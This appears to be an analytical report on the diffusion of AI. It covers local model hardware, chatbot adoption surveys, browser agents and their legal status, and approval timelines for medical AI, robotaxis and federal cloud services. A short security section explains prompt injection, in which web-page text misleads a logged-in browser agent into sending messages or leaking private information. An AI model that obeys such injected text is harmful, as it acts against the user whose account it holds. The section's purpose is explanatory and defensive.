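Some home computers have more memory than a gaming card. Apple's share a single pool of up to 512 gigabytes between the main and graphics processors, according to *Silicon Showdown* (2026). Users can also compress a model further. In *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the best model for a laptop with 128 gigabytes was DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight it would need 142 gigabytes, but a volunteer compressed it to 80.8 by storing most of the weights in about 2 bits each. The same treatment would shrink Kimi K3 to roughly 800 gigabytes, still too much for the largest Apple machine.

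Speed is the other limit. To produce each token, the processor has to read all the weights that the model uses for it. A conventional model with 70 billion weights reads about 40 gigabytes per token at 4 bits. A top Apple laptop from 2024 could read 546 gigabytes a second, enough for at most about 14 tokens a second, and in practice the model ran at 8 to 12. Newer models often use a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only a small share of the weights for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion weights but uses about 5 billion at a time, and it ran at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop.

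People without a large graphics card can run a model from ordinary system memory, but slowly. In *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026), a study of language models for clinical use, a model with 27 billion weights ran on the main processors of two ordinary computers, producing 2.4 tokens a second on the faster one and 0.6 on the slower. A 700-token answer would take about 5 minutes on the first and 19 on the second, which is fast enough for summarising records overnight but not for conversation.

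### The lag to a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that small models that run on a gaming card trail the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It based this on score trends for the two groups. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.4 on GPQA and 12.4 on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The lag was longest when people judged the answers, which fits that warning.

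Small models have improved a great deal since then. In April 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and fits on a gaming card. It scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 10 for the best model that ran on a 128-gigabyte laptop two years earlier. These scores are for the full-precision versions, and compression to 4 bits typically lowers them by 1 to 3 points. By mid-June the best open-weight model of any size, GLM-5.2, had scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60, both on a slightly later version of the index.

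A score does not convert directly into a lag, and forecast lags are longer for harder work. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Osman, who founded a company that works on local AI, has little reason to be pessimistic. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier on AISI's short hacking tasks. If both figures are right, a hacking skill that first appeared in a closed model in February 2026 would reach a gaming card around the end of 2027. That lag of about 22 months is about twice the top of Epoch AI's range. Part of the difference may be that benchmarks with short questions don't test whether agents can keep working through long tasks.

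Hardware has also become more expensive because AI data centres have bought up so much memory. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of personal computers to fall about 14%. Local AI needs more memory than most other things people do on a home computer, so the shortage probably affects it more. Epoch AI's 2025 price for an RTX 5090 predates the shortage. Better models can make up for higher memory prices, since Qwen3.6 27B needs less than a quarter of the memory of gpt-oss-120b and scores higher, but people who don't yet own a suitable machine face a higher entry price than in 2025.

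### Third-party hosts and home users

The strongest open-weight models are too large for home computers, so most people who use them depend on somebody else's servers. Krywko reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after announcing Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights lets a company like Moonshot draw on data centres that other firms have already built. Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

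A laptop that produces 40 tokens a second around the clock makes about 3.5 million tokens a day, so it would take more than 11 million such laptops to produce 40 trillion in a day. This rough figure is too high, because a host's total includes the text that users send in, which computers read much faster than they write. Still, it would take a very large number of home users to match one host's volume.

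Universities and companies can also run open models on their own servers. The physicists' *Blueprint* mentions this as a way to keep data away from outside companies, and the hardware can do other scientific computing when nobody is using the model. An institution that can afford a few dozen cards can run a model that no household could, without depending on a host.

Nobody has to register a downloaded model, so it's hard to know how many people run one at home. Lambert calls Hugging Face download counts very noisy and writes that "we largely have no visibility into" businesses' use of open models. An automated system may download the same file thousands of times, and a whole office may share one downloaded copy. Meta acknowledges that most deployments of large models still rely on the cloud, which suggests that home use is a minority of unknown size.

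The software for running models locally is widespread and easy to install. Meta's original code for its Llama models required an Nvidia card, but the free program llama.cpp does not. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes llama.cpp as the base of popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio. New models do not always work in llama.cpp immediately. *Silicon Showdown* found a delay between a model's release and its support in the software that runs it efficiently, which adds a little to the time before people can run it at home.

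For routine work, local models can already replace a paid service. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026), political scientists ran five open models on one MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory to sort texts into categories. A typical batch of 500 took between 5 and 29 minutes. The commercial services took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per text, or about 8 to 14 minutes for the same batch if sent one at a time. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that local models handled everyday chat better than questions that needed long reasoning or technical expertise. A person who wants a letter rewritten or survey answers sorted may not need a frontier model, and has been able to do this work at home for some time.

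## How do chatbots and browser agents spread through equipment people already have?

Few people own a computer that can run a strong open-weight model, but billions own a phone that can reach a model on a company's servers. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*, 2025). By late September 2026 it had 1.2 billion (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), about one person in seven worldwide. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026). A monthly count is easier to raise than a weekly one because it includes less frequent users, and many people probably use both products.

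ChatGPT's weekly users grew about eightfold in the two years to October 2025 and about 1.5-fold in the next year. Growth has slowed in percentage terms, but ChatGPT is still adding tens of millions of users a month. DoNews' Chinese-language report *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts the total at 900 million in February 2026, which implies gains of roughly 25 million users a month over that winter and about 40 million a month from February to September. More than 100 million people now pay for it, so more than nine in ten users probably do not.

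### Compared with the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) regularly survey Americans aged 18 to 64. Their paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compares the adoption of generative AI with that of older technologies, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, 39.4% of the people surveyed used generative AI, as Delcid, Gao and Jeon (2024) reported in a Harvard student newspaper. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three.

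The lead is smaller at work. In late 2024, 27% of employed people had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Bick and colleagues found that it had spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did, and that it outpaced both older technologies only when they included use at home. This could be because approval slows adoption, since employers often choose workplace software but nobody approves what people do on their own phones. A simpler explanation would also fit, which is that early chatbots were better at helping with homework and recipes than with most jobs.

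The same survey has continued every quarter. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 44.6% of working-age adults used generative AI in the third quarter of 2024, 54.5% a year later and 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. (The 2024 figure is five points above the one first published for roughly the same period, so differences of a few points between surveys deserve little weight.)

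Adoption jumped suddenly and then rose more slowly, which doesn't look like an ordinary S-shaped curve. If the logistic formula's ceiling is 100%, the rise since 2024 implies a steepness of about 0.4 a year. At that rate, it would take 11 years to get from 1% to 44.6%, but generative AI got there less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. With a ceiling of 70%, the climb would still take almost six years. The jump makes sense if most people already had everything they needed to try a chatbot as soon as they heard of it, and the slower rise makes sense if those who held back had some other reason. Of the 51% of US adults who don't use chatbots, 60% cite lack of interest rather than lack of access or technical ability, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on a Pew Research Center survey.

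### Arriving inside other products

Many people reached chatbots through products they already used. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults for Epoch AI in March 2026 and asked recent users how they had reached each service. Among Gemini users, 47% had seen an AI answer at the top of a Google search, while 39% had gone to Gemini's own site or app. Among Microsoft Copilot users, 61% had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel. Among Meta AI users, 55% had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. A company whose software already has a billion users can put a chatbot in front of them with an update.

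This also makes it harder to say who counts as a user. Someone who reads an AI summary above the search results may or may not tell a pollster that they use AI. Recent American estimates vary a good deal across Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), and the other two surveys.

| Survey | Date | Who counts as a user | Share |
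|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Adults who use AI chatbots | 49% |
| Ipsos | March 2026 | Adults who used an AI service in the past week | About 50% |
| Rainie and Anderson | May 2026 | Adults who used a large language model in the past week | 65% |
| FRED | April to June 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | 61.8% |

The estimates differ partly because the FRED figure leaves out people over 64, who tend to use AI less. But the Ipsos survey and the Rainie and Anderson survey both asked all adults about the past week, only two months apart, and their results still differed by 15 points. Frequency is even harder to measure. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February, while the Ipsos figures for March imply that only about 8% used AI on six or seven days of the previous week. People may overstate how often they use AI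 when a question doesn't ask about a particular week. When Ipsos asked again in August, the share had risen from 8% to 19%, according to Edelman in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Because both rounds come from the same polling series, that rise is better evidence of growing use than any comparison between pollsters.

### How much work chatbots do

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that counts of users leave out hours of use. The quarterly survey of working-age adults covers hours, at least for paid work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which people had help from AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

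Dividing the second pair of figures by the first gives a rough idea of how heavily each user relies on AI. If users work average hours, AI assisted with about 14.5% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. So about three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and the rest from heavier use. Respondents estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours, or a little over two hours a week for each full-time user, but it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without help.

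Surveys disagree about AI use at work even more than about use in general. Pew found that 21% of US workers use AI in their jobs, according to The Next Web. Gallup found in February 2026 that 50% did, but that only 28% of workers used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Almost half of the AI users in Gallup's survey therefore used it less than a few times a week.

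The use is also spread thinly, in that most occupations have some AI use but AI is the normal tool for very few tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it. For more than 40% of individual tasks, at least a fifth of the people who do the task use AI for it, but for less than 3% of tasks do at least half.

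Looking things up is the most common use. In the Ipsos survey, 80% of AI users had used it to find information or get recommendations, 59% to write or edit, 55% for advice or learning, and 37% for technical work such as programming or data analysis. One in ten had used it for friendship or companionship. Among employed people who had used AI in the past week, 20% said it now did parts of their work they used to do themselves, and 15% had taken on tasks they would not have done without it. Good Morning America reported that 20% of chatbot users in Pew's 2026 survey had asked for medical advice.

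Good figures for companies are scarcer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 2.5 million businesses use its products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That figure doesn't show what share of all firms this is or how much each one uses the products. Chatterji and colleagues found that publicly traded American companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise tend to be larger and more valuable, and to spend more on research. Early-career workers at those companies use it especially intensively.

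Staff also often use AI without waiting for their firm to buy it, which makes the firm's decision less important. Among people in the Ipsos survey who used AI for work, 50% relied only on a personal subscription or a free service, 33% relied only on a service their employer provided, and 11% used both.

Equipment doesn't fully explain adoption, though. Phones and browsers are about as common in western Europe as in the United States, yet *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that AI adoption at work is much higher in the United States. The differences are associated with the make-up of the workforce, the kinds of firms, how they manage people and whether they encourage staff to use AI.

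Providers also limit use. About a third of AI users told Ipsos that they had to wait before sending more messages at least once or twice a month. Their phones could have sent more, but the provider was short of capacity or wanted them to pay.

### How a browser agent works

A chatbot gives its user text to act on, while a browser agent takes the action itself. For example, a user could ask an agent to unsubscribe from every promotional email that arrives more than twice a month. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which the agent thinks, acts, observes the result and thinks again.

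1. Software around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the page that is open in the browser. It can use the page's underlying structure, a screenshot or both. If it uses the structure, it gives each button, link and text box a number.
2. The harness sends this description and the user's request to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model replies with one action, such as clicking on element 1582.
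3. The harness carries out the click in the browser. The browser then sends the email service the same sort of request that it would send if the user had clicked. The user is already logged in, so the email service treats the request as the user's own.
4. The page changes, the harness reads it again, and the model chooses the next action.
5. The cycle repeats until the model judges that the job is finished or stops to ask the user something.

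*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that an agent working from screenshots picks a point on the screen instead of a numbered element. Some agents are whole browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. Others are add-ons, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which works inside the browser sessions a person already has open, according to *Building Browser Agents* (2025). Chrome and Edge are adding agent features too, so for many people the agent will arrive in an update to a browser they already use. A few agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus, use a browser on the provider's computers.

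### Why the website does not have to agree

The older way to connect two services is an application programming interface (API), which a company builds so that other firms' software can exchange data with its own. The company decides who gets access, what they may do with it and what it costs. An AI assistant that books restaurants through APIs needs an agreement with each booking platform, while a browser agent needs no agreement or API access because it uses the web pages that the platforms already publish for people.

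The two approaches have spread at different speeds. Google's AI search began taking restaurant bookings in the United States in November 2025 and reached the United Kingdom in April 2026, with eight partner platforms (Rijo 2026, *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them*). Perplexity launched Comet to its top-paying subscribers on July 9, 2025, and opened it to everyone worldwide on October 2. Perplexity did not need to find a booking platform in each country first, though Google may have gone slowly for reasons unrelated to its partners.

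How much this matters depends on the task. In Yang and colleagues' data, the top five websites accounted for 97% of requests involving music and 96% of those involving professional networking, so an AI company could cover nearly all of either with five contracts. The top five accounted for only 28% of requests to manage accounts and 35% of requests to shop for services, and no company is going to negotiate with every dentist and plumber who has a booking page.

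Agents don't always succeed. According to *Building Browser Agents*, one early research system completed about 59% of a benchmark of tasks on real websites, and the developers of Browser Use, an open-source framework, reported 89.1%. At 89.1%, an agent would complete five such tasks in a row only about 56% of the time, if failures were independent. More recent agents did better on simpler tasks. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven of them on booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum on a test website, and all seven finished every task, usually within three minutes.

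### How many people use agents, and for what

Far fewer people use agents than chatbots. In the Ipsos survey, 9% of AI users, or under 5% of all US adults, had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously. Three months later, in a survey of 7,675 adults for the public relations firm Channel V Media, 8% used agentic AI and 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. Restaurant booking was the most popular task, followed by groceries, but no single task drew more than about 12%, and only 5% would let an agent buy a car. Rijo points out that the firm sells services to brands that want AI systems to recommend them, and that it put current use at 7% in its own email to journalists. Both surveys cover agents of every kind, so the share using a browser agent must be smaller.

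Companies' own figures also need care. Wang and colleagues list 50 million users for OpenAI's browser agents, but that is the number of paying customers who could use them. They list 2.4 million for Comet on the same basis, and 6 million for Claude for Chrome. According to Sina, in September 2026 OpenAI had more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its products for delegating longer jobs. That is about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and much of the work is programming rather than browsing.

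Yang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people do with a browser agent. They studied hundreds of millions of requests that Comet's desktop users made between July 9 and October 22, 2025. The period is short, and most of the team worked at Perplexity, which makes Comet, but outsiders could not have seen these data.

Their results show how quickly use can grow when a company removes its own restrictions. Of the people who adopted Comet's agent, 60% did so in the last three weeks of the fifteen-week study, the only period when Comet was open to everyone. But the average user from the first group to get access was twice as likely to try the agent as one who arrived after the general opening, and made nine times as many requests to it. Enthusiasts had signed up early, so a count of new users would overstate how much extra work the agent was doing.

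Of the requests to the agent, 55% were personal, 30% were for work and 16% were for education. Productivity tasks such as editing documents and managing accounts made up 36%, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The most common single task was help with exercises on course websites, at 9%. People in digital technology jobs made up 28% of the agent's users, and use was higher in countries with higher incomes and more years of schooling. None of these users needed a new machine, but they had to be comfortable letting software act on their behalf.

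### Websites that refuse

Many website owners would prefer to keep agents out. An agent doesn't look at advertisements, and a shopper who relies on one may never see the other products a shop wants to promote. Websites have traditionally turned software away with a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated visitors may read, but nothing forces those visitors to comply. Perplexity argues that its assistant works like a human assistant and so need not follow rules for bots, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a review of the safety features of AI agents. The *Index* also reports that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, documented Perplexity crawlers that did not identify themselves.

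Agents are hard to detect because they use a real browser, often on the user's own computer and home connection. When Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's bot detection, it caught only one of seven agents. They then trained a classifier to tell the agents from 56 students by how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. It identified all seven agents almost perfectly. That result comes from a single test site, and developers could make agents behave more like people, so this method may not work for long.

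A newer standard, Web Bot Auth, lets an agent prove its identity. The agent's operator signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. A signature is much harder to fake than a name. But signing is voluntary and makes an agent easier to block, so operators have good reason to sign only if websites treat signed agents better, perhaps by letting them in where they block unknown software.

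### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon went to court over the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet. The dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). One of Amazon's complaints was that Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A federal trial court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the case is decided, barring the agent from buying things on Amazon for its users.

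On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw that order out. It found that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges reasoned that it is the user who accesses the site (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). They also wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

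Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The underlying lawsuit continues, according to Begeek's *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web* (2026).

The case concerns whether a browser agent needs the website's permission as well as the user's. If the user's permission is enough, an agent can work on any website from the day of its release. If the law also required the website's permission, the agent's developer would need the consent of every site it visited, as developers of software that uses APIs do. Rijo's article reads a lot into the decision when it tells retailers that no statute lets them bar this traffic. The decision was a pretrial assessment of Amazon's chances on one type of claim, in one part of the country.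 It also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to detect and block the agent, but for now it can't rely on a court to block it.

### Security

An agent has to read web pages to use them, and some pages contain text written to mislead it. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model treats that text as instructions from its user. A misled chatbot may give a bad answer, but a browser agent is logged in as the user, so it may send a message or reveal private information. *Building Browser Agents* notes that early reports on Claude for Chrome found that weaknesses of this kind remained.

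Developers handle the danger differently. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps, while Comet carries on by itself once started, according to the *Index*. The *Index* found no safety evaluations specific to Comet and no testing by outsiders. Approval requests make an agent safer but slower, since the user has to keep watching. People already seem cautious about agents. In Channel V Media's survey, only 18% thought they were a good idea and 41% were unsure.

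### Who can still say no

Hosted chatbots and browser agents reach users without anyone's prior approval, but other people can still refuse them afterwards. Those people lose that power in stages as more of the system moves onto the user's own computer.

| What a person does | Can the model's provider refuse? | Can a website refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a hosted chatbot a question | Yes | No website takes part |
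| Uses a hosted browser agent | Yes | Yes |
| Connects a browser agent to a model running at home | No | Yes |
| Asks a model running at home a question | No | No website takes part |

The provider's power is the broader of the two. When the provider refuses a type of task or closes an account, the decision applies on every website at once, because every step of the agent's cycle passes through the provider's servers.

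A website controls only what happens on its own pages. It can ask for a code sent to the user's phone, limit how many orders one account may place, or suspend the account, and these measures work whether the agent's model runs in a data centre or on a local computer. But if Amazon blocked every agent, people could still send them to other shops. A website's control also depends on detecting the agent, and Cloudflare's system detected one agent in seven.

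## What slows AI that needs a licence, a contract or a new building?

A website can block a browser agent only once the agent visits, whereas AI that needs a licence, a government contract or a building permit can't be used until it has one. Medical software, driverless taxis, government purchases and data centres all involve several waits. The official's decision is often one of the shorter ones, though people tend to picture it as the whole delay.

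### Medical devices

In the United States, software that helps doctors find disease on a scan usually counts as a medical device. Its maker can't sell it for that purpose until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes it. The FDA has three main routes to authorization, and the right one depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on sale.

| Route | What the maker must show | Share of AI authorisations | Median review, 1995 to 2024 | Median review, 2024 |
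|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market | 96.2% | 134 days | 151 days |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind but poses only low or moderate risk | 2.5% | 264 days | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk device is safe and effective | 1.3% | 349 days (four devices) | No figure |

A typical AI device spends four or five months under FDA review, although 510(k) reviews have taken from 7 to 722 days. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives the long-run review times, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives the 2024 figures. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, calculated the shares from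 the FDA's list of 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026.

The slower De Novo route mainly affects the first maker of a new kind of device. Each De Novo decision creates a new device category, and later makers can use the 510(k) route by citing the first device. Of the 40 AI devices that took the De Novo route, 22 opened categories in which the FDA has since granted 181 clearances.

The FDA authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025, an average growth of about 35% a year. These totals count each authorised version of a product separately, and Alshahrani puts the number of distinct devices on the whole list at 1,195. Even so, the review seems to delay each product without limiting how many are authorised.

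The review times leave out the work a company does before it applies. For AI devices, that work may be lighter than people expect. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that only 27 of 952 entries listed a registered clinical trial, and earlier research that Alshahrani cites found that most evaluations used past data from a single hospital. Lighter testing makes the application quicker but gives weaker evidence that the device will work at other hospitals.

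FDA reviews of medical devices in general have slowed. In the first half of 2026 the average 510(k) decision took about 156 days, a week longer than in 2025, according to MedTech Dive (2026). Premarket approvals averaged 599 days, up from 402, though a few outliers account for much of the rise. The FDA cut more than 3,000 staff in 2025 and is now trying to hire more than 2,000. It had already reported missing its total-time target for 510(k) applications from fiscal year 2024. A draft agreement with the industry would lower that target from 128 days to 112 between 2028 and 2032, MedTech Dive reports. Meeting the lower target would save a typical maker only about six weeks compared with the 2026 average.

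Updates may matter more for software. A company that runs a chatbot can change the model whenever it likes, while a medical software company has to judge whether each change affects safety, performance or intended use, and may have to apply again. Harrison.ai, an Australian company, asked the FDA in October 2025 to relax this for several kinds of radiology software. Makers that already had clearance for a related device could have skipped some or all of the 510(k) process if they monitored their products after sale and trained users. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The refusal became final on September 17, according to 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

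The FDA offers a limited way to avoid repeated applications. A maker can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. The plans work better for changes a company can foresee, such as retraining on more scans, than for a switch to a new kind of model.

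The FDA has not settled how to judge devices built on large language models. Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that it had not yet authorised any. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in which it asked the public how it should assess and monitor devices that use generative AI. A company with such a product can't estimate its wait from the median for scan readers, because the FDA might ask it for quite different evidence.

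### Getting paid, and getting used

FDA authorisation lets a company sell a device but doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, decides separately what it covers, and a device that fits no existing billing code can wait years for coverage. Of 281 technologies that the FDA authorised from 2016 to 2019 through its routes for newer or higher-priority products, 64 were new enough to need a new payment route. Only 28 of those had even nominal coverage when researchers checked in 2022, and the median wait was 5.7 years. Devices with the strongest clinical evidence didn't get covered noticeably sooner.

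Those 64 technologies were not all AI, so this comparison is rough. If an AI device took the De Novo route at the 2024 pace and then waited 5.7 years for coverage, the FDA's review would take about one of the nearly seven years. Most AI devices are less novel than those that take the De Novo route, and a hospital can buy software out of its own budget if it expects to save staff time.

In August, Medicare's administrator, CMS, proposed a faster route to coverage in *Regulatory Alignment for Predictable and Immediate Device Coverage Pathway* (2026). Medicare would propose coverage on the day the FDA authorised a device and aim for a final decision 60 to 90 days later. This would save time because Medicare, the FDA and the maker would agree beforehand on what the clinical study had to show. But the route would be open only to devices that the FDA has designated as breakthroughs and whose makers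 have not yet begun the main study. It would cover few 510(k) devices, so most AI products would not qualify.

Hospitals then decide for themselves. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of 2,203 American hospitals surveyed in 2025 used AI to help interpret medical images, the area in which the FDA has authorised most AI devices. 73% used it to write up notes from recordings of consultations, a task that generally doesn't need FDA clearance. The share using any generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, although in 2024 only another 25% had said they planned to adopt it within a year. The survey counts a hospital as a user even if only one department has the software.

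A hospital's existing software supplier also affects whether it uses AI. Hospitals whose patient records run on Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI than similar hospitals with other suppliers. AI that comes with the records system may save a hospital some of the work of installing and connecting a separate product. Hospitals in larger groups were also more likely to use AI.

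### Driverless cars

Rules for driverless taxis in the United States vary by state, and California's are among the most demanding. Two agencies share the job. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry passengers. A company has to obtain:

1. a DMV permit to test with a safety driver in the car;
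2. a DMV permit to test with nobody at the wheel;
3. a DMV permit to deploy the cars to the public;
4. CPUC permits to carry passengers, at first without charge and later for a fare.

The agencies' steps can overlap, but each new stage draws on the company's record in earlier ones. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, got California's first permit for testing without a driver in October 2018. In December 2022 it applied to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and the CPUC approved this in August 2023. The CPUC's decision took about eight of the 58 months between the two permits. Waymo spent the rest testing, improving the cars and working through the earlier stages.

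Arizona required much less, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, almost three years before that CPUC decision. The difference is due partly to California's permits and partly to San Francisco's hills, fog and crowded streets. Even in Arizona, Waymo took 11 years to get from the start of the project to a public service.

In a more recent example, the DMV extended Waymo's driverless permit to the San Diego area in November 2025, and public rides began there in September 2026. Waymo spent the months in between getting ready, though it may have needed the CPUC's agreement for part of that time.

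Waymo also has its own approval process. It opened in Dallas in February 2026 to people on an interest list, and let anyone hail a car in August, after nearly 150,000 people had ridden. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless testing on Dallas freeways as the last step before the company offers those routes to the public. No regulator required the interest list. Texas used to require little more of driverless cars than registration, insurance and obedience to traffic law, and passed a law requiring state authorisation only in 2025.

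These steps are getting shorter. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo opened to everyone in mid-October, only about six weeks after its first public rides there in September. Denver opened at the same time, and the three launches brought Waymo to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, Electrek's Fred Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

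Waymo completed a state record of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data that Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about 357,000 rides a week, but only about one ride a month for every 25 Californians. If Waymo's national total is near the 4 million trips a month in the headline of Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026), California accounts for more than a third of it.

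More permits alone would not raise these numbers, because every extra ride takes up time in a car that somebody has built, charged and cleaned. Hubbard notes that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger, because they have to reach the next customer or return to a depot. A company serving a chatbot also pays for each answer, but it can instantly move spare computing power from one city's users to another's.

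Permits can also end suddenly. In October 2023, the DMV suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Less than three months earlier, the CPUC had given Cruise the same permission to charge fares as Waymo. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the taxi business the following year.

Cars without a steering wheel or pedals also need a federal exemption from safety standards written for human drivers, and the law limits each manufacturer to 2,500 exempt vehicles a year. In June 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it would decide on these exemptions in months instead of years. Waymo's current service doesn't need an exemption because its cars still have a steering wheel and pedals.

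### Government purchase

Before a US federal agency uses a company's cloud service, such as a hosted chatbot, it has to establish that the service is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is meant to let all agencies rely on one thorough review, but each agency still has to give its own permission to use the service.

Under the older process, a provider had to document its security controls, find an agency willing to sponsor it, and then wait for FedRAMP's review. These steps often took years in total, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). Finding a sponsor was especially hard for newcomers, because an agency had little reason to take on the work for a product it had never used, and it couldn't easily use a product that had no authorisation.

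FedRAMP (2025) acknowledges that it was slow to authorise services. By mid-2024 it had authorised fewer than 350 in ten years, and fewer than 50 a year in the last five of those years. More than 75 services that already had an agency's approval were waiting for its review. At 50 a year, clearing that backlog would have taken about 18 months, even with no new applications.

FedRAMP then moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. By June 2025 it was taking 30 days or less from submission to authorisation, and it finished the fiscal year in September with 144 authorisations and no backlog. GovWhitePapers, a publisher of material for government buyers, says the average was over 12 months in fiscal 2024, and that FedRAMP improved while losing 50 staff and about half its budget. So most of the old review time seems to have been spent waiting in the queue, though FedRAMP may also have checked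 less.

The 30 days cover only the official review, which is the last step. That review became about twelve times faster, but a provider that spent a year on documents and another finding a sponsor would have saved less than a year out of three.

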